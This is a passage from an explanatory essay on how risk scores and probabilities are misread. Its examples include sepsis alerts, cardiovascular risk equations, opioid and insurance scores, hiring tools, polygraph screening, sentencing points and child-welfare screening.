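Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8 for the first version. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reports its sensitivity and false positive rate at both ends of that range for 60,507 admissions in North Carolina, of which 1,663 (2.7%) involved sepsis. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

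| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 47% | 1,580 | 27,700 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 1,410 | 15,900 | 12.2 |

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 8 avoids about 11,800 false alarms but misses about 170 more cases, or one extra miss for every 71 false alarms avoided. The higher cut-off is therefore better only if a miss is less than 71 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would keep the cut-off at 5 if a false alarm takes a nurse two minutes, but the choice is much harder if false alarms often lead to unnecessary antibiotics and intravenous fluids.

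These sensitivities make the model look better than it is because they include scores from after treatment had started. In a separate analysis that left out sepsis caused by COVID-19, only 20% of the patients with sepsis had reached a score of 8 at least 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. Epic replied in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review that most of its customers use a lower cut-off and would get earlier alerts. It had told the Michigan researchers that a higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms. Both replies are correct, but a hospital can't both lower and raise the cut-off for the same alert.

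### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each trained it locally. For each system they found the cut-off that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

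| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Cut-off | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians began to suspect sepsis, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the problem of alerts that come after the doctor already suspects it. But the same score still means different things at different sites. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

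Even the 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%.

A high AUC can also depend on easy comparisons. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 overall, but two-thirds of their encounters were emergency visits that did not end in admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of patients had sepsis.

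The number of false alarms depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts, because the software can flag one patient many times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals with a cut-off of 25. It found 6 false alerts for every true one when counting each patient once, and 24 when judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

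Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after one fires, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later alert that would have been right. Their hospitals had not fitted the model to local patients. Doing so might have improved these results, but it would not remove the problem with muting.

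In *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic told TechTarget that most published studies had tested its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to test and adapt the models locally. The new results support the first point. But in August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 health care organizations still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

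### What happened to the patients?

The tests show that the model misses many cases, but not how many patients were harmed as a result. Most of the studies count a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, so in those studies a doctor eventually noticed the cases that the model missed. A miss could still do harm if the absence of an alert reassured the doctor and delayed treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Patients whose sepsis neither the model nor a doctor noticed don't appear in the figures.

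The evidence for alarm fatigue is weaker. Researchers in these studies counted false alarms but did not measure how often staff dismissed a correct alert, or how many patients got unnecessary antibiotics because of a false one. It is still reasonable to expect that staff who see 24 false alarms for every true alert will start to ignore the warnings.

An alert that is usually wrong can still save lives if it gets someone to the bedside sooner, and some evidence suggests that alerts help. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. They warn that staff may have started to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies of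 various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them.

### Heart risks that were too high

The main complaints about sepsis scores are missed cases and false alarms. For heart disease, American doctors had a score that was meant as a probability, but it was too high for many patients. The Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013 by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The accompanying guideline used 7.5% as its main cut-off for prescribing cholesterol-lowering statins to people without heart disease.

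The equations used data from people recruited decades earlier, when heart disease was more common. DeFilippis and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Calibration and Discrimination Among Multiple Cardiovascular Risk Scores in a Modern Multiethnic Cohort*, found that the equations overestimated risk by 86% in men and 67% in women. At that rate, a man with a true risk of 5% would get an estimate of 9.3% and qualify for a statin.

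In 2023 the American Heart Association published replacement equations, called PREVENT, based on more recent data from over three million adults. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations* (Anderson et al., 2024) estimated that the average risk among eligible adults would fall from 8.0% to 4.3%. If the cut-offs stayed the same, the number of people meeting the criteria for a statin would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

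Many of the 17 million people were not taking statins, and those who were may still have benefited, because a statin can help someone whose risk is below 7.5%. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) used somewhat different methods and estimated that about 14 million people would lose eligibility for statins and 2.6 million for blood pressure drugs. It projected that this would lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or roughly one for every 150 people who lost eligibility.

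More accurate probabilities could therefore lead to more heart attacks, because the old overestimates had acted like a lower cut-off. A guideline committee can lower the cut-off if it thinks preventing one heart attack or stroke justifies the side effects and costs of treating 150 people for a decade. The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure did something similar when it adopted PREVENT. It recommends offering drugs to people with moderately raised blood pressure if their risk is at least 7.5%, whereas the previous guideline used 10% on the old equations. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the PREVENT figure also includes heart failure.

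### A score in a pain patient's file

NarxCare, a program sold by Appriss, gives doctors and pharmacists several three-digit scores for a patient's risk of misusing opioids or other controlled drugs. One, the Overdose Risk Score, comes from a machine-learning model whose details Appriss keeps secret. Prescribers can't read the score as a percentage or tell from the number alone how likely an overdose is.

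Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes the case of Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. In July 2020 a hospital admitted her and gave her opioids. On the fourth day, a staff member told her she would get no more, mentioned "how high some scores are in your chart", and discharged her while she was still in pain. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

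Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation. Her two dogs took opioids and sedatives, and the state's database listed their prescriptions under her name. Appriss told Wired that pets "very rarely" raise a patient's score and that a score should never replace a doctor's judgement. But most states require doctors to consult the prescription databases, and those who don't can lose their licences. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than their colleagues also risk prosecution, so a high score is hard for them to ignore.

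The refusal of care is well documented in Kathryn's case, and the letter ties at least part of it to NarxCare. How often this happens is less clear. According to research cited by Wired, 43% of American clinics refuse new patients who need opioids, so many patients would have trouble getting opioids even without a score. Kathryn was also taking a sedative that is dangerous when combined with opioids, and a careful doctor might have changed her treatment for that reason alone. But cutting patients off is also risky. Among people on long-term opioids, those whose prescriptions were stopped without effective alternative care had nearly three times the risk of a fatal overdose.

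Opioid risk scores are also likely to raise false alarms, since only about 0.5% of adults are addicted to opioids, according to Wired. The base rate would be higher among patients already taking large doses, but many of them are seriously ill. In one study, 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged for visiting many doctors had cancer.

When Wired published its article, no peer-reviewed study had shown that NarxCare was safe and effective. Later in 2021, in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid risk metric*, Cochran and colleagues compared its opioid score with patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. Such a comparison can show whether people with higher scores report more misuse, but not how likely an overdose is at a particular score or whether patients do better when doctors see the score.

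Appriss has also given conflicting accounts of what goes into the scores. Its marketing mentioned medical records and criminal justice data, but the company told Wired that the scores use only the state prescription databases. Outside researchers can't determine which account is correct without access to the model.

### An average stay as a limit on cover

A disputed program called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, based on records of similar patients. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used it for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public insurance for older people.

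In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used predictions from nH Predict to cut off payment even when the patients' doctors said they needed more care. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family say they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care after UnitedHealth stopped paying. The company says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and does not decide what the insurance covers.

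If insurers did use the predictions as limits, even a perfect model would have caused harm. Suppose it correctly predicts that half of patients with a certain injury will need more than 20 days of care. An insurer that stops paying on day 20 will cut off that half too soon.

The plaintiffs also allege that the model has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of appealed denials are overturned. But they say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that rate applies to denials, then of 10,000 denials, 20 are appealed and 18 are overturned. Those outcomes are very weak evidence about the other 9,980, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and many others may be too ill or too poor to try.

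In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of its duty to act in good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A US Senate subcommittee had reported in October 2024, using the insurer's own records, that UnitedHealth's rate of denying requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase does not show how many of the denials were wrong or how many were due to nH Predict.

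## What do hiring scores measure, and what harm is documented?

An employer learns almost nothing about the good applicants it turned away, because they go to work somewhere else, whereas UnitedHealth learns about some of its mistakes from the few patients who appeal.

Employers get scores from typing tests, personality questionnaires and, increasingly, software that reads applications. Most of these scores are supposed to predict how well someone will do the job. Psychologists call the correlation between test scores and later performance the test's *validity*. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Like the AUC, validity doesn't give anyone's chance of success.

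### The same test at three companies

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for working out what share of a company's hires would succeed. The answer depends on the test's validity, the share of applicants the company hires, and the base rate of success. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, then

share of hires who succeed = P(score above cut-off and performance good enough) / P(score above cut-off).

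This is the positive predictive value, with "hire" as the flag. The figures below come from applying the method to a test with a validity of 0.5, which is high for a hiring test.

| Applicants who would succeed | Successful hires if the company takes the top 80% | Successful hires if it takes the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 57% | 78% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.6% |

If half of applicants could do the job, a company that uses the test to hire the top 20% gets 78 successes per 100 hires instead of 50. If 95% could do the job, the test adds fewer than five successes per 100 hires, which might not cover its cost unless a single bad hire could do serious damage. If only 5% could do the job, the test triples the success rate, but 85 of every 100 hires still fail.

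The middle row also shows why a company that needs to hire most of its applicants can't expect much from testing them. Weak tests help even less. O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, which reproduces part of the tables, lists a test with a validity of 0.15 that raises the success rate among hires from 5% to 9%, even if the company hires only the top twentieth of applicants.

Taylor and Russell took their base rate from a company's present employees. Those employees had already passed the company's existing selection methods, so the tables show what a test adds to those methods. A company that drops its interviews when it buys the test may get a lower success rate than the one in the tables.

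### The applicants nobody observes

Suppose the company in the middle row has 1,000 applicants and hires the 200 with the highest scores.

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 156 | 44 |
| Rejected | 344 | 456 |

The company sees only the first row, so it knows that 78% of its hires succeeded but not that it rejected 344 of the 500 applicants who would have done well. It also can't tell whether the test works. If the scores were random and 78% of all applicants could do the job, the company would still expect 156 successes and 44 failures among its hires, but it would have rejected 624 good applicants instead of 344.

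Checking whether higher-scoring hires do better than lower-scoring ones helps, but it can make a good test look poor because all 200 hires have high scores that vary little. In this example, the correlation between score and performance is 0.5 among all applicants but only about 0.26 among the hires. Psychologists can adjust for this, but the usual adjustment assumes that scores predict performance in the same way below the cut-off as above it, and the company has no performance data below the cut-off. The missing data also limits checks of calibration. An employer can find out whether hires with a predicted 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time, but it can't check a 30% prediction for someone it rejected.

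Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, avoids the problem by assuming that an employer tests everyone and then hires without looking at the scores. In Allred's invented data for 1,000 people, when a test has a validity of 0.52, 79% of people in the highest score group succeed, compared with 14% in the lowest. When the validity is 0.19, the figures are 67% and 41%, so a low score would be a poor reason to reject anyone.

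Two of Allred's other invented tests both have a validity of 0.65. On one, everyone in the top four score groups succeeds, but people with low scores perform at every level from terrible to excellent. An employer that hired only from the top groups would think it had a perfect test and would never discover how many good people it was rejecting. On the other test, low scorers reliably do badly, and many high scorers fail too. An employer would notice those failures because it would have hired the high scorers.

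Few employers will hire people with low scores to find out how they would perform. Lenders can look at how a refused applicant handled other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, but a rejected job applicant's performance reviews at another company are private and may be for a different kind of work.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In lie-detector screening, outcomes are unobserved and the base rate is very low. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists considered whether American agencies could use polygraphs to find spies among their staff. They imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph test with an AUC of 0.90, which was more accurate than they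 thought the research justified.

| Cut-off | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The sensitive cut-off puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for each spy it catches. The strict one classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but labelling every employee loyal would be correct 99.9% of the time. Moving from the sensitive cut-off to the strict one spares 1,559 loyal employees from suspicion but misses six more spies. The change is worthwhile only if missing a spy is less than 260 times as bad as wrongly suspecting a loyal employee, and many security officials would say it is far worse.

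The real test is probably less accurate than the hypothetical one. All 57 studies that the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory. Someone accused of stealing a particular file knows whether they did it, but an employee asked whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person may be unsure what counts.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph accuracy was too low to justify relying on it for screening employees in federal agencies. If agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead to an investigation, and no one should lose a job because of the test alone. The committee accepted that polygraph screening might deter spies and prompt confessions, but these benefits depend on people believing in the machine, whether or not it is accurate. The committee also compared the polygraph with medical screening,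 where doctors use imperfect tests for rare diseases but usually have a better test for the patients who are flagged. There is no better test for lying.

A 1988 American law barred most private employers from using lie detectors. According to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002), Senate testimony before the ban estimated that 400,000 workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing a polygraph test. This figure can't be a simple count, since nobody knew which of the workers who failed had told the truth. Congress exempted government agencies from the ban, and the article reports that 62% of police departments required applicants to take a polygraph test, up from 19% in 1964.

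Congress also told the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to revise its polygraph programme in light of the scientists' report. But the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed ending polygraph screening as only one of several options, alongside expanding it.

### A score from 0 to 5

Eightfold AI sells software that helps employers, including Microsoft and PayPal, sort job applications. In January 2026 two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold secretly gathers information about applicants and gives each one a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, for "likelihood of success". It also alleges that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates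 and often discard the rest before a person reads their applications.

The phrase "likelihood of success" suggests a probability of doing the job well. But the complaint quotes Eightfold's own marketing as saying that the model learns from outcomes such as which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs. To that extent, the score predicts whether employers will choose someone, and their past choices may have been poor ones. (The software also compares applicants with high-performing employees, but those are people whom somebody hired.)

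One advantage of using interviews and offers as training data is that the employer knows these outcomes for every applicant, including those it rejected. Eightfold could therefore check its predictions even for applicants who score below any cut-off. But accurate predictions would show only that the model imitates recruiters well.

The score also can't be read as a percentage chance of getting the job, since two candidates for one vacancy can both score 4 out of 5 but can't both have an 80% chance. Eightfold describes the score as a match between a candidate and the requirements of a particular position. It calls specifying those requirements "calibration", which is unrelated to the statistical meaning of the word, that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. One of its engineers also describes the score as a "calibrated prediction", and an employer could easily confuse the two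 meanings.

As with the hospital's isolation rooms, a recruiter who will interview the top ten candidates whatever their scores needs only a good ranking. But a recruiter who rejects everyone scoring below 3 needs to know how many people with a 2.5 would have done well.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and wasn't invited to interview for either. The complaint doesn't give her scores, which she says she never had a chance to see, so it can't show that a low score kept her from getting an interview.

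Her legal claim doesn't depend on showing that. The plaintiffs argue that an Eightfold report is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the law that lets Americans see and dispute their credit files. If so, Eightfold could break the law even with accurate scores, because applicants were entitled to know about the report and to correct mistakes before an employer rejected them because of it.

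Eightfold disputes the claims. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it is a software company, not a consumer reporting agency, and that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. The case had moved to a federal court in northern California, where Eightfold was still seeking dismissal in July 2026. The dispute over where the data come from is partly factual, so it may be hard to settle without access to Eightfold's systems.

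### How a label becomes a rejection

Rejected applicants may be told little about why they were turned down. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (Cathy O'Neil, 2016) describes an older case in which Kyle Behm, a student who had been treated for bipolar disorder, applied for a minimum-wage job at a Kroger supermarket. He had to take a personality test that sorted applicants into red, yellow and green. He never got an interview, and learned why only because a friend who worked there told him the test had "red-lighted" him. The store rejected him based on a colour that gave no estimate of how likely he was to do the job badly.

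In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege something similar on a much larger scale. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. If so, probably no one read his application carefully, but we can't tell from the timing whether the software used a score or what his score was.

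In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the court found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Sorting may only change the order in which a recruiter reads applications, while screening can mean that nobody reads some of them.

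In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination (Insurance Journal, 2026). Workday had argued that California's law didn't protect people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. The judge found a sufficient link to California in the allegation that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She did not decide whether the tools had discriminated against anyone. The case concerns unequal treatment, so even a victory for the plaintiffs wouldn't necessarily show that an employer had misread a score.

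### Why there are so few measured harms

Many people have alleged that misread hiring scores cause harm, but very few harms have been measured. Employers and their suppliers hold the data, applicants rarely see their scores, and companies don't publish how well their hires perform. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but those records won't show how people it didn't hire would have performed. The scarcity of measured harm is therefore weak evidence that the scores are harmless.

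Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. If 45% of women and 50% of men score above the median, the *impact ratio* for women is 45/50, or 0.9.

Such an audit can reveal differences between groups, but it doesn't check whether people with high scores do the job better than people with low ones. A tool that scored applicants at random would get impact ratios close to 1 and pass, though it would be useless to the employer and would reject good applicants. A low ratio is a good reason to ask what the scores are based on, but it doesn't prove that individual scores are wrong. The city's rules also don't require audits to cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday case.

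New laws may not lead to much more disclosure. Colorado has repealed its original AI law, and the replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, has narrower notice and disclosure duties, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026). If Kistler and Bhaumik win their case, applicants could gain the right to see their Eightfold reports and correct errors such as a wrong employer or a missing degree. But an applicant who learned that she had scored 2.5 would still not know how many people with that score could have done the job.

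## Do judges, doctors and caseworkers read scores correctly?

People often misinterpret a test result even when they have every figure they need. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if 1 person in 1,000 has the disease and the test has a false positive rate of 5%.

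If the test catches every case, testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance that a positive result is correct is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and 27 answered 95%. Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question with 61 doctors and students in Boston for *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014). Of these, 14 got it right, and 27 again answered 95%.

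Someone who answers 95% has probably taken "5% of healthy people test positive" to mean "5% of people who test positive are healthy". Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) describes it as one way base-rate neglect arises.

A quiz question about an unnamed disease may not show how doctors think about patients. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Daniel Morgan and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American practitioners descriptions of typical patients and asked how likely each disease was before and after a test. The table compares their median answers with the ranges that published research supports.

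| Disease and test | Estimate before test | Research | Estimate after positive test | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |

The practitioners overestimated the base rate for breast cancer and the strength of the test for the heart patient. For breast cancer, they started from a base rate roughly 20 times too high but judged the strength of the mammogram about right. They moved the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, a factor of 19, which is within the range of 13 to 27 that research gives for the mammogram's likelihood ratio. For the heart patient, they multiplied the odds by 21, when the exercise test justifies a factor of less than 3.

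### Ten women in 1,000

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people reason badly about such problems largely because of how the numbers are presented. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people the same problem in two forms.

- Percentages: 1% of women have breast cancer. Of those who have it, 80% test positive. Of those who don't, 9.6% also test positive. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?
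- Counts: 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. How many of the women who test positive have cancer?

The answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. In the second form, the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to add them up. In the first form, the reader has to multiply each percentage by the size of the group it describes, and many people skip that step. Across 15 such problems, people reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer later found a similar improvement among 48 doctors, from 10% to 46%.

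Those results look unusually good compared with later ones. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, 2017) pooled 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved the problem when it gave percentages and 24% when it gave counts, so about three-quarters still got it wrong with counts.

Critics dispute both why counts help and how much they help in practice. Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman argued in *Base-Rate Respect* (2007) that counts help because they show which group is part of which, and that a diagram can do the same for percentages. In *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results* (2016), Stefania Pighin and colleagues repeated the one study that had reported a large benefit for patients and attributed the benefit to how the answers had been scored.

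A more basic limit is that, unlike in the puzzle, doctors in a clinic usually aren't given the base rate. A doctor who wrongly believes that 50 of every 1,000 such women have cancer will get the wrong answer in either form.

Stating a risk as a count can also change a decision without correcting any error. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of being violent, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent. The risk was the same, but the count may have made the violent patients easier to picture.

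### How high is "very high"?

Words leave even more room for disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Researchers who study AI advice also use such words differently. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues cite one study that treated 75% confidence as "high" and another that treated it as "medium".

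In child welfare, a family can be labelled "very high" risk even when the predicted event is unlikely. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States whose tool predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years. The tool labelled about 17% of referrals "very high" risk. Only about 2% of cases had a recorded removal, so even if all of those children had been labelled "very high", only about 12% of that group would have been removed. A caseworker who takes "very high" to mean that removal is likely would be wrong more than eight times in ten.

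### A tick on a Virginia judge's form

In 2002 Virginia introduced a points scale for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies, hoping to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points and, if the total is below a cut-off, ticks a box on the judge's form to recommend an alternative punishment. The score appears on a later page and ranks the defendant against others, but the form does not give a probability of reoffending.

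The tick made sentences lighter. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with nearly identical ones just above it. Those with a tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where they received one. They also gave alternative punishments to 16% of the defendants without a tick.

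Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for having been to jail or prison five times. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. The judges were probably not misreading the score. Courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes, and a judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him. Among defendants without a tick, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black people than white people with similar scores, which is harder to defend.

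Judges might also have departed from the tool's recommendation because they knew something about the defendant's risk that the tool had missed. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building their own prediction model and found no sign that its estimates explained when judges departed from the recommendation.

Overall, people with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones, but the share going to jail or prison did not change. Reoffending did not clearly fall either, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. The published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In its simulations, judges who strictly followed the tool would have sent fewer people to prison but given young defendants longer sentences.

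After Virginia introduced a separate scale for sex offenders, sentences for rape fell by about 24%, even though ticks on the scale could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. Judges may have taken the absence of a tick as a sign that a man was safe, although the form showed only how he ranked. Stevenson and Doleac prefer an explanation that several judges suggested to them: a judge who wants to be lenient can point to a low score if the man commits another crime.

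### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to study what call workers do when a score is wrong. Between August 2016 and the end of 2017, some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's true history, so the screening tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

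The tool marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which a worker could turn down only with a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of these cases for investigation, but only 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.

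The correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that the workers were right. The investigations are better evidence. Among families in the same 11 to 15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers still investigated 57% of the wrongly marked cases, compared with about 45% of all cases. Some of the families in the wrongly marked cases had correct scores just below the cut-off, though, and might have been investigated anyway. In a longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that workers tended slightly to over-rely on the tool where a supervisor had to approve a refusal.

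The workers were also well placed to spot this fault. They had heard the caller's account, could look up the records that the tool had misread, and had learned the job before the tool was introduced. Dutch probation officers, in contrast, had heard in a staff podcast that their own judgement was no better than tossing a coin. The faults in OxRec's formulas would also have been much harder to spot, because nothing in a suspect's file would have looked wrong.

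### Scores before lunch

The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied introduced its tool in December 2021. Teams of caseworkers met in the morning and the afternoon to decide which reports to investigate. They had about 15 minutes for each report. Because of a technical limitation, only the morning teams could see the scores.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the scores made a small difference, mainly by reducing the share of low-risk referrals that teams sent for investigation. When teams that saw the score did investigate a low-risk family, they were more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal inquiry. The scores did not lead to more investigations of high-risk families, and the effects faded over time.

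The evidence for this is weaker than the setting suggests. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same, so the sessions probably differed in other ways. The researchers describe comparing both sessions before and after the launch, but also concede that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Their results on whether families were reported again conflict, so the study can't show whether children were better off. Vaithianathan also belongs to a research centre that helped develop a similar tool for Douglas County, Colorado.

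Recordings from Douglas County help explain why such scores might have little effect. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. Only some teams had access to the score, which they were supposed to look at after reaching a first decision. Their screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and the percentage of children with that score who would be removed from home within two years, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

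One team member called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". A 12 is well below an even chance of removal, though the description would be reasonable if it meant that the family was fairly typical. Children with scores below 9 had a risk of less than 5%, and those with a score of 20 had a risk of 35%. If the team had seen these percentages, it could have weighed the risk of removal against the harm of an unnecessary investigation.

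Nobody questioned scores that matched the team's decision, but caseworkers usually explained away those that didn't, often by pointing out that the tool took account of a family's past but not the latest report. This was true, and sometimes a good reason to overrule the score, but the teams used it to keep their original decision in almost every case. Only two decisions changed, after scores of 16 and 20.

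### Do calibrated probabilities change what people do?

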